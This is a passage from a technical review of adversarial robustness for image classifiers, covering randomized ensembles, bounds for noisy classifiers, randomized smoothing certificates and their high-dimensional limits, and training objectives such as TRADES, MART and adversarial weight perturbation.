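Suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 0.9 for the right class. Their weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the attacker can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. Moving the image by 1 against either weight vector makes that classifier's score negative, but fooling both at once would take a change of more than 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, which exceeds the limit. The attacker can therefore fool either classifier when it is used alone. If the developer tosses a coin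 to decide which one runs, the attacker has to guess and succeeds half the time.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this a matching penny configuration, after the game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. They define an image's matching penny gap as the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool on its own, minus the highest probability of an error that any single change can achieve. In the example it is 1 − ½ = ½. They proved that

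$$R(\text{random choice})=\text{average }R\text{ of the members}-\text{average gap}$$

The gap is zero if the members have parallel decision boundaries, because one change then fools every member that can be fooled. At the other extreme, infinitely many linear classifiers are placed around a single data point, each vulnerable in a different direction. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, but choosing among them at random reduces the risk to 0.

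### How much an attack can cost a noisy classifier

Adding noise to the input amounts to choosing at random among infinitely many classifiers, one for each value of the noise. The matching penny gap is hard to compute for a deep network, but Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, found a way to limit the damage from an attack without analysing the network at all. They use the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart. For densities p and q it is

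$$D_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta-1}\log\int q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right)^{\beta}dz$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and as β approaches 1 it becomes the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² turns the clean and attacked images into two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and with means at most ε apart in ℓ2 distance. The divergence between them is at most βε²/(2σ²). By the data processing inequality, later computation cannot increase this divergence, so the same bound applies to the distributions of labels that the network gives the two images.

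Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, turned this into a limit on lost accuracy. An attack can add an error only when a draw on the attacked image and a draw on the clean image give different labels. The probability that they agree is at least e^(−D−H), where D is the divergence bound and H is the entropy of the labels on the clean image, which is zero if the label never varies. Hence

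$$R_{\text{attacked}}-R_{\text{clean}}\le 1-e^{-D}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-H(x)}\big]$$

where both error rates include the noise. The same paper gives a simpler bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With Gaussian noise the loss is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

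The table below applies both bounds to an attack of ℓ2 length 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The Rényi column uses β = 1 and assumes that, under noise, each clean image gets one label 90% of the time and another label 10% of the time.

| Noise σ | Divergence D | Largest loss, Rényi bound | Largest loss, total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 90 points | 68 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 points | 38 points |
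| 1 | 0.125 | 36 points | 20 points |

Pinot and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 networks with more than 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against attacks of this length. The guarantee is much weaker for the usual ℓ∞ attack, whose ℓ2 length can reach 1.74. At that length and σ = 0.5, the total variation bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 92 percentage points.

The bound limits how far accuracy can fall, so it is only useful if accuracy under noise is high before the attack. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and guesses at random loses no accuracy under attack. For noise in a hidden layer, ε has to be replaced by the largest change an attack can make to that layer's values, which may be much larger and is hard to calculate. The same rescaling that lowers a network's training penalty can also remove the effect of hidden noise.

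### Can a random choice beat every fixed classifier?

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier h₁, some mixture of h₁ with a second classifier has a lower risk under attack. The second classifier, h₂, is the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. This is a stronger claim than the Rényi bound, which does not show that a deterministic classifier would do worse than a randomised one. In the paper's illustration, an attacker can flip eight points for an ordinary classifier, seven after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average for a mixture.

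The theorem assumes two classes and an attacker who does not randomise and who incurs a penalty for making changes. In one version, the penalty is λ for every input changed. The mixture runs h₁ with a probability q greater than both λ and 1 − λ. Fooling h₂ alone gains the attacker 1 − q, which is less than the penalty, so it is never worthwhile. Fooling h₁ alone gains q instead of 1. The second classifier thus reduces the gain from attacking the first without making any new attacks worthwhile.

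Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, the game can have an equilibrium in which both sides play deterministically. They considered an attacker who faces no penalty unrealistic, but standard robustness tests let the attacker change every image up to the radius without penalty. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to games in which the attacker may also randomise.

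Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10 that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. They measured 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But according to Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, an attacker can always fool the second network. If so, and if the first is as robust as the single network, the mixture's accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be 55%. On the 58% of images where the first network can be fooled, the attacker can target it and fool the mixture at least 80% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker can target the second network and fool the mixture at least 20% of the time. The mixture's accuracy is then at most 45%.

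Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) had explained the inflated figure in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, which showed that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples even when it computes the average exactly. In the example with two linear classifiers, the average cross-entropy is highest, at about 0.60, for a change halfway between the two directions of attack. That change lowers each score by only 0.71 and fools neither classifier. A change that fools one of them has an average loss of 0.54, so PGD would miss it, and the measured accuracy for this image would be 100% when the true figure is 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack that goes through the members one by one, and under it the mixture was less accurate than a single adversarially trained network. EOT, which also averages loss gradients, can fail in the same way.

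Their 2023 paper gives an exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, and let p be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either one but no single change fools both. A random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

A fair coin is then the best choice, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). This result holds for any classifiers, any number of classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, but it compares the randomised classifier only with its two members. The members should therefore be about equally robust and have different weaknesses. Different weaknesses are hard to achieve because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks.

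Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to train better ensembles. On CIFAR-10, under their own attack, one adversarially trained ResNet-18 (a common image network) had 48.7% robust accuracy. A random choice among four independently trained copies had 51.4%, and a random choice among four trained to complement each other had 52.13%. A deterministic ensemble that averaged the outputs of four networks had 52.15%. The random choice took a quarter of the computation for each image, since it ran one network instead of four, but it was no more robust than averaging.

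For two classes, there is a general reason to expect this. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, against an attacker who faces no penalty, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Let s(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "class 1". Drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1, and answering "class 1" whenever s(x) > t, gives the same probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to guess t, because for an image of the other class, the change that raises s the most fools every threshold classifier that any change could fool. The random classifier's risk is therefore at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and the best of them has a risk no higher than that average.

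When the randomness is Gaussian noise on the input, each threshold classifier is a form of randomised smoothing, though the best threshold may not be the one half used in a majority vote. A vote over many draws gives almost the same answer every time, so it loses the benefit of unpredictability and has to gain robustness from a better decision boundary. The gain sometimes outweighs the loss. In the earlier example, averaging the two linear scores gives a classifier that no change shorter than 1.27 can fool on that image, whereas the coin toss fails half the time.

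The proof allows the deterministic counterpart to be more complicated than the members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a four-point data set on which no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two linear classifiers with a fair coin gives a risk of 1/4. The deterministic classifier that matches this risk has a bent boundary. Randomness can therefore help when a developer must choose from a restricted set of classifiers, as when training a network of fixed size.

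*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input while retaining their performance. With more than two classes, though, some loss of expected robust accuracy can be unavoidable when the randomness is removed. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points arranged in a ring, each with its own label. Each pair of neighbours shares a region that the attacker can move either point into. A deterministic classifier has to give one label there, so it can protect at most two of the five points, and its risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can give each neighbour's label half the time in every shared region, which reduces the risk to 1/2.

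The ring needs an odd number of points, so two labels are not enough, because neighbours in conflict would have to alternate between them, which is impossible around an odd ring. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also constructed distributions where the advantage of randomness approaches 1/2. Their results apply to all possible classifiers, but only to data consisting of finitely many points.

The theorems on when randomness helps probably matter little for ordinary photographs. If no two inputs with different labels are within 2ε of each other, a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists and randomness cannot improve on it. When ε is small enough that people can barely notice the change, few photographs of different objects are likely to be that close. The main obstacle for real networks is finding a robust classifier by training, which theorems about all possible classifiers do not address.

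### Training on the noise and the example of Gao and colleagues

Developers usually train a network to tolerate the noise added at test time, but a network that gives the same label for every draw of the noise gains nothing from the attacker's uncertainty about the draw. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) proved for a simple problem that the protection from the noise strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant to it, meaning that its answer depends less on the draw.

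Their input is a single number x. It comes from one of two equally likely classes, y = +1 or −1, with a normal distribution centred on y and a variance of 1. The attacker may move x by up to ε. They compare four systems:

- The undefended classifier answers with the sign of x.
- The noisy classifier answers with the sign of x + θ, where θ is normal with mean 1 and variance σ².
- The trained classifier subtracts the mean of the noise, answering with the sign of x + θ − 1.
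- The voting classifier takes the majority over many draws of the trained one. With enough draws it again answers with the sign of x.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. The table gives this share for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, along with robust accuracy as a share of all inputs.

| System | Clean accuracy | Still correct, among those first correct | Robust accuracy, among all inputs |
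|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |
| Noisy | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.609 |
| Trained on the noise | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.638 |
| Majority vote | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |

By their measure, which excludes inputs misclassified before the attack, the noise helps, and training and voting then remove the benefit. As a share of all inputs, these effects are reversed. Out of 1,000 inputs, the undefended classifier gets 841 right and the attack flips 150 of them, leaving 691. The noisy classifier gets only 711 right before any attack, and the attack flips 102 of those, leaving 609. The attack does less damage because the noise has already turned many vulnerable inputs into ordinary errors, but the noise has also lost 130 correct answers. Training and voting recover all of that loss, so in this example they increase robust accuracy.

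No defence could have raised the last column above 0.691. If the attacker moves every input by 0.5 towards the other class, the two distributions are centred on ±0.5, and even the best classifier is right only 69.1% of the time. The undefended classifier already reaches this limit. A normally trained image network is far below its own limit. The one that Pinot and colleagues tested had 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under PGD.

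Two other features of the example do not carry over to deep networks. In the example, training on the noise only moves the boundary back to where it was, but a deep network trained on noise learns a different function, which may itself be more robust. Voting restores the undefended classifier in the example for the same reason that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. That reason does not apply to a deep network, because its boundary is curved.

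The theorem is therefore weak evidence that noise training and smoothing work against each other in deep networks. Gao and colleagues found that attacks on image networks succeeded more often after training on a defence's noise, but their success rate also excluded images that the network misclassified before the attack. That rate and robust accuracy over all images can both rise if training on the noise restores enough correct answers.

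## Mathematical proofs: what randomised smoothing guarantees and where the guarantee stops

A majority vote over many noisy copies of an image loses the benefit of unpredictability, but its robustness can be proved. If the base classifier gives most noisy copies the same label, no change to the image smaller than a certain ℓ2 radius can alter the vote. The proof works for almost any base classifier, so a developer can add adversarial training and internal noise without invalidating it, though they may not make the radius larger.

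### From differential privacy to the exact radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first such guarantee. Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely alters the distribution of the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised scoring function A is private in this sense if, for any two images x and x′ within the allowed distance and any set S of outputs,

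$$P(A(x)\in S)\le e^{a}\,P(A(x')\in S)+b$$

where a and b are small when there is a lot of noise. The average score of each label then obeys the same inequality. It follows that the top label keeps its lead if its average score on the clean image is more than e^(2a) times the runner-up's plus (1 + e^a)b.

This guarantee is valid but loose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved it by calculating how large the Rényi divergence between two distributions of labels must be before their most likely labels can differ. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

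$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The runner-up can have at most the remaining probability, 1 − pA, and substituting this for pB gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this radius is about 1.16. For the same probabilities, the Rényi method gives about 0.95, and the privacy method, using the standard rule for Gaussian noise, gives about 0.28. No method can guarantee a radius larger than 1.16 from these two probabilities alone, because for any larger change to the input, the vote flips for some base classifier with the same probabilities.

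### The worst possible base classifier

With two classes, the proof compares noisy copies of the clean image x with noisy copies of the attacked image x + δ. All we know about the base classifier is that it gives label A to a share pA of the noisy copies of x. The proof works by finding, among all classifiers that do this, the one that gives label A to the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ.

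Such a classifier should use label A where points are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side away from the attack. This argument applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

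For this classifier, label A's share of the second cloud is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

and no other classifier with the same pA can do worse. At σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, label A keeps at least 91% of the votes after an attack of length 0.5 and at least 63% after one of length 1. The worst case reaches 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. With more classes, the same argument limits how much a rival label can gain, and R is the distance at which the two limits meet.

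Because the worst-case classifier is linear, the formula gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary. It can badly underestimate the robustness of other classifiers. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every input, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius at one of those inputs. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists nearby.

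### Certifying an image

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

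The second batch must be new because a label that wins a small vote has probably received more than its true share of votes, and reusing those votes would exaggerate its lead. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.99, and so a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. The remaining 0.1% is the chance, for each image, that the reported radius is too large.

The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius even when they all get the same label. If all n copies get label A, the lower bound on the probability of A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows.

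| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. The next table shows this trade-off for the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images.

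| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25, for instance, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

The guarantee also applies to the exact vote, but a user sees only a sample of it. An attacker who stays just inside the radius cannot change the winner but can make the vote nearly even. A user who runs a statistical test on a small number of copies will then often have to abstain.

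### Why the other two defences leave the guarantee intact

The proof uses only the probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and it requires the same rule to label noisy copies of both the clean image and the attacked image. That rule can be random. If a network gives the noisy copy z label A with probability h(z), the Neyman–Pearson argument works with h(z) in place of a yes-or-no answer. Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem for "any deterministic or random function".

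The training objective therefore has no effect on whether the guarantee is valid. Adversarial training, gradient penalties and ordinary training each produce a network with fixed weights, and the theorem covers all of them. Dropout or weight noise at test time is also compatible with the guarantee, on two conditions:

- The internal noise must not depend on the original image, except through the noisy copy. Otherwise an attack could change the labelling rule as well as its input.
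- The network must make a new, independent draw for each copy, because the confidence bound assumes independent votes. A user who kept one dropout pattern for all 100,000 copies would be certifying the network with that pattern only.

Internal noise cannot replace input noise in the formula, because σ refers only to input noise. This theorem therefore guaranteed nothing when Nemcovsky and colleagues set the input noise to zero and took a vote over the predictions of a network with noisy weights. Lecuyer and colleagues did allow noise to enter at a hidden layer, but they limited how much the earlier layers could magnify a change to the input, scaled the noise to match that limit, and let no connection bypass the noisy layer.

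Processing each noisy copy before classifying it also preserves the guarantee, but discarding some of the copies may not. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses systems that keep only the copies that the network labels with high confidence. If such a system discards nine copies in ten and labels 90% of the rest A, then only 9% of all the copies are both kept and labelled A. The proof limits how fast this 9% can change, but it does not directly limit changes in the 90%, because an attack can also alter how many copies are kept.

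Their simplest counterexample uses a single number as input, with σ = 1. The base classifier changes its answer at zero, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above +1. At an input of −0.1, the label for negative numbers gets 57.6% of the surviving votes. Putting that share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the winner of the filtered vote changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

The same mistake matters for real networks. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier with a confidence filter, at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5. Applying the formula to the surviving votes gave 60% certified accuracy, while a valid calculation, which counts discarded copies in the total, gave 32%. Without the filter, valid certified accuracy was 39%. They also searched 128 images and found 12 pairs of inputs where the label changed inside the supposedly certified radius.

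A valid guarantee may still have a small radius. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if pA is 0.99 and 0.82 if pA is 0.95. Dropout at test time could therefore shrink the radius by lowering pA, and adversarial training could enlarge it by raising pA. Both defences can affect the certified radius only by changing the votes, and the theorem does not establish whether either one will raise or lower pA.

### High-dimensional ℓ∞ attacks

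An attack that changes each of d pixel values by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. Dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d therefore gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.35/255. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, where d is 150,528, the same ℓ2 radius gives 0.76/255, which is less than one step of pixel brightness.

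The usual ImageNet test lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Certifying robustness to all such changes would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies of the image, this requires a σ of at least 1.6, even if every copy gets the same label. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

Other kinds of noise do not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. As in the earlier linear example with equal weights, independent noise mostly cancels in the total but an attacker's changes do not, so an ε of roughly σ/√d shifts the total about as much as the noise does. Because the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier, including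 this one, the example limits the ε that smoothing can certify.

More precisely, for symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel, no certificate based on pA and pB alone can exceed an ℓ∞ radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

At σ = 0.5, with 99% of votes for one label and 1% for another, this limit is about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is below the usual test radius, so changing the shape of the noise cannot raise the guarantee to that radius at that noise level. Some shapes are far worse than Gaussian noise. With uniform noise of the same variance, the limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.14/255 however one-sided the vote is.

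*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. Blum and colleagues showed that a guarantee for every base classifier requires the noise distribution to look nearly the same after any shift the attacker can make. These shifts can be as long as ε√d and point in many perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of them. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance on at least 99% of the pixels must then grow in proportion to d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its noise needs about seven times the standard deviation. They concluded that using Gaussian smoothing and then dividing by √d is close to the best possible method.

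In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a similar limit that holds even when the noise distribution varies from image to image. The choice of noise does matter for ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes to all pixels. At an ℓ1 radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues certified 59% of images using uniform noise, compared with 39% for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise.

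These limits are less discouraging for photographs, where higher resolution does not have to reduce the certified ℓ∞ radius because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues showed how to turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images twice as wide and twice as tall, by averaging each block of four pixels before classifying. Averaging halves the noise, so the larger image can take twice the σ, and the certified ℓ2 radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

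This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that, after smoothing, some classifier can still distinguish any two images that are at least 1 apart. They considered this assumption very mild, but for ℓ∞ it covers pairs of images that differ in a single pixel value, which a classifier of photographs can safely ignore. The theorem still limits what anyone can prove for arbitrary high-dimensional data using the votes alone.

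Several later methods also try to ignore unimportant differences. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space that omits directions in which the data hardly vary. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions and proves an ℓ2 radius for the original image.

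Another approach is to measure properties of the base classifier beyond its votes. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier method that does this, but it was about 100 times slower.

A developer can also choose the noise level separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the usual guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region, and reports good results at both small and large radii. This eases the trade-off between clean accuracy and radius, but Yang and colleagues' limit also applies to image-dependent noise.

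### Uneven effects on classes

Strong noise also reduces accuracy far more for some classes than for others, which average accuracy doesn't show. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 nearly always moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 14. If all the points with a certain label lay inside a ball of radius 10, almost every noisy copy would land outside it, even for an image at the centre. The label would then lose the vote for every image, so the smoothed classifier would never predict it.

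Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that smoothing shrinks compact regions like this one and measured the effect on CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise. Per-class accuracy ranged from 68% to 93% at σ = 0.12 and from 21% to 73% at σ = 1. Cats had the lowest accuracy in both cases.

The average certified radius can hide this loss if it leaves out misclassified images. As σ increased from 0.12 to 3, the average among correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. But when Mohapatra and colleagues counted misclassified images as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32.

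Training on noisy images helps because it expands the regions that smoothing will shrink. Without it, accuracy on the worst class was 0% at a σ of only 0.12. But the expansion and shrinkage do not cancel exactly. At σ = 1, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 22% to 28%, while 50 copies reduced it to 3%. A developer who combines noise training with smoothing should therefore check the accuracy of each class.

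### The cost of sampling

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that, at that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. This reached 65% accuracy, although the classifier abstained on 12% of the images.

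Fewer copies are often enough for a moderate radius. If 99% of the copies get the same label and σ is 0.5, a sample of 100,000 certifies a radius of about 1.15, and a sample of 1,000 certifies about 0.99. The smaller sample takes a hundredth of the computation and reduces the radius by 14%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives general approximations for this relation between radius and sample size. Radii near the upper limit need many more copies. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes at least 218,000, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

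Other researchers have tried to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) builds on an analytic approximation to the distribution of the network's outputs. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then adjusts its predictions on a calibration set so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also accepts a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs rather than for each input separately.

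An average guarantee is adequate for estimating certified accuracy on a test set. It is less useful for a single image from an unknown source, because calibration normally assumes that new images resemble the calibration set, and an attacker can choose one that does not. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the 0.1% error rate comes only from the random noise the user adds, so it applies to any image, including one an attacker has already altered.

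## Benchmark experiments: changing the training objective

The smoothing guarantee does not depend on how the base classifier was trained, but it covers only small ℓ∞ radii. Against the usual ℓ∞ attacks, the best measured results come from changing the training objective. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained and 71% for the best network six years later. The record has since reached 75%. Most of this rise came from training larger networks on more data, using an objective from 2019.

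### Adversarial training and TRADES

In symbols, the adversarial training objective that Mądry and colleagues used is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

with PGD approximating the inner maximum. Two choices mattered a great deal. When the network was too small, training against PGD taught it to give every image the same label, although it could learn perfectly well from unaltered images. And at large radii, networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD at all.

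Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

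The second term measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. It does not depend on the true label, and β sets its weight. On a ResNet-18, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 27% to 51% and lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 82%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with earlier objectives on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255. One of these objectives, by Ross and Doshi-Velez, penalises the loss gradient. Another has a consistency term like the one in TRADES, but compares the clean image with a copy with random Gaussian noise added.

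| Training objective | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0% |
| Consistency under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Consistency under random noise gave almost no robustness, as the earlier analysis of random changes would predict.

TRADES beats adversarial training here by almost ten points, but this lead is less certain than it looks. Croce and Hein later measured 53.1% for the same network under AutoAttack. The overestimate may be larger in some training runs, since *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases where the method's measured robustness is too high. When training stops also affects the comparison.

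### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training instead reaches a point after which further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training images but raises it on the test images. They called this robust overfitting.

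The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of the network. For a CIFAR-10 network facing ℓ2 attacks of length 128/255 (about the usual budget of 0.5), it reduced the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With this change alone, the original PGD training matched the best methods of the time, including TRADES. Much of the apparent benefit of the newer objectives may therefore have come from comparing them with a baseline that had trained for too long.

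Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the size of the weights and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. No single remedy was significantly better than early stopping. A regulariser that seems to improve adversarial training may only be delaying the overfitting, so a fair baseline is adversarial training stopped at its best point, chosen using held-out images rather than the test set.

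### MART and adversarial weight perturbation

Two methods from 2020 modify adversarial training in different places. MART, which Wang and colleagues proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong before any attack. If p(x) holds the predicted class probabilities and p_y(x) is the probability of the true label, the loss is

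$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

BCE is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty when the most likely wrong label has a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, so it has the same purpose as the second term in TRADES. The factor 1 − p_y(x) nearly removes this term for images that the network already labels confidently and correctly. On RobustBench, a network trained with MART and extra unlabelled images has 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 56.3% under AutoAttack.

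Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), by Wu, Xia and Wang, attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'}L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's size. At each step the developer attacks the images, moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights. This favours weights around which the robust loss is flat, and is meant to narrow the gap between robustness on training and test images. An older copy of the RobustBench table, reproduced in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a network trained with AWP and extra data at 88.25% clean accuracy and 60.04% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is almost four points higher than MART's for a network of the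 same size.

### Penalties on the gradient

To first order, adversarial training is a gradient penalty, so a developer might hope to use the penalty directly and skip the attacks. The penalised network's 0% in the table above is discouraging, but the penalty may have been too weak to change the network much, since its clean accuracy was about the same as that of a normally trained one (95.29%).

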